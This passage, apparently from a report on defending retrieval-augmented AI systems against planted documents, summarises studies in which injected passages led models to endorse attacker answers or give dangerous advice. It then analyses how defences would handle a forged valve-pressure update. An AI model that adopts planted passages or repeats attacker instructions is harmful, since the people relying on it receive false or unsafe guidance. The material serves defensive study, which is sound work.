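Dahal and Xiong tested the simplest kind of warning, an added instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, endorsements of the attacker's answer rose from 35% without the warning to 61% with it on HotpotQA, and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The judge gave no definite verdict on some answers, but these can't account for the increases. Even if every undecided case without the warning were an endorsement and every undecided case with it were not, endorsements would still have risen from 44% to 61% and from 53% to 55%. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 endorsement verdicts where it gave a definite answer.

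String matching showed a smaller rise on HotpotQA, from 60 answers containing the attacker's wording to 72. The warning removed that wording from seven answers and introduced it into 19. The rise on Natural Questions, from 64 to 70, could have been due to chance.

Dahal and Xiong don't establish why the warning backfired. A planted passage typically states its answer directly, while genuine passages may only imply theirs. A model told to distrust weak evidence might therefore discard the genuine passages first. Some other results fit this explanation. When nothing was planted, the warning cut appearances of the attacker's wording on HotpotQA from 17 to 4, so it didn't make the model more prone to give false answers in general. The warning also reduced matches from 27 to 21 when the planted passages were written so that they would mislead only in combination with genuine ones.

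The instruction didn't identify a suspect passage, so this didn't test a warning label attached to one document. It also doesn't show that asking a model to weigh evidence always fails. TrustRAG's second stage does that in a more structured way, and it probably accounts for most of TrustRAG's large reduction in endorsements on the same HotpotQA questions.

A model can also detect a conflict and still give bad advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote six conversations about subjects such as health and finance. The conversations introduced misleading documents along with genuine ones and kept both in the context from one turn to the next. The researchers asked the model to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and asked it what to do in the fourth.

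| Model | Mentioned a conflict | Gave dangerous advice at the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |

The models that mentioned conflicts most often also gave dangerous advice most often. Within each model, dangerous advice was about as common after an answer that mentioned a conflict as after one that didn't.

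The absolute figures are much too high, because Yu and colleagues found that their automated judges overestimated danger by a factor of two to nearly four. They present the study as a diagnosis, not a measurement. They also counted a conflict as noticed if the answer contained certain words, and "however" alone accounted for about half of the matches. But human reviewers found the same gap in a smaller sample. Of the replies that acknowledged a conflict, the share that still recommended something dangerous rose from 33% for the smallest Qwen model to 91% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

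Prompts made the models mention conflicts more often, but had mixed effects on dangerous advice. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty raised its mentions of conflict to 87% and cut dangerous advice from 67% to 35%, though human labels showed a smaller reduction of about a third. The same prompt raised Llama-3-8B's mentions to 92%, but its dangerous advice rose from 39% to 47%.

Another prompt told the models to consider sources and give more weight to recent ones. It barely helped the 32-billion-parameter model, which Yu and colleagues say deferred to recent documents even when their claims to authority were false. This is a problem for the valve question, because both the bulletin and the forgery are presented as updates.

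These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. Thornton's results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. With two planted documents among seven, Llama 4 repeated the attacker's instructions in 14 of 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.3 did so in 7. However, the questions were about tasks such as bypassing a login system, so the difference may come from the models' training to refuse such requests rather than from better judgement of evidence.

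### Which responses keep the bulletin

The ten valve passages are a hard case for these methods too. The likely results below are inferences from how each one works.

| Response | What happens to the bulletin | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers combined by keyword | Its 30 bar gets one vote against eight | 40 bar |
| Re-ranking | The model reads it if it ranks high enough | 30, 40 or 60 bar |
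| Sparse attention | The model reads it without interference from the forgery | 30, 40 or 60 bar |
| Balanced evidence | It appears with the forgery and two manuals | 30, 40 or 60 bar |
| Combined keyword and embedding search | It stays if it names the valve as the engineer does | 30, 40 or 60 bar |
| Quarantine with review | Withheld, then restored | 40 bar at first, then 30 bar |

RobustRAG loses the correction without excluding any document. It would count eight votes for 40 bar and one each for 30 and 60, then discard both rare figures. Its guarantee doesn't cover this case, because only one passage is useful, one is malicious, and the other eight are wrong.

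Sparse attention and balanced evidence are the most reliable ways to keep the bulletin in the context. Balancing also raises the bulletin's share of the passages from one in ten to one in four if there are no neutral passages, but the forgery gets the same advantage. The model still has to choose between two documents that are both presented as the latest information, and neither method favours the true one.

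Only the review adds new evidence, namely the manufacturer's confirmation. Until it arrives, the assistant could show the engineer all three figures with their sources and say that the limit is in dispute. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the operator shouldn't leave this to the model, because it might describe the dispute accurately and then recommend 60 bar. A separate program can detect that the retrieved passages give different limits, block any single recommended figure, and send the question to someone who can phone the manufacturer.
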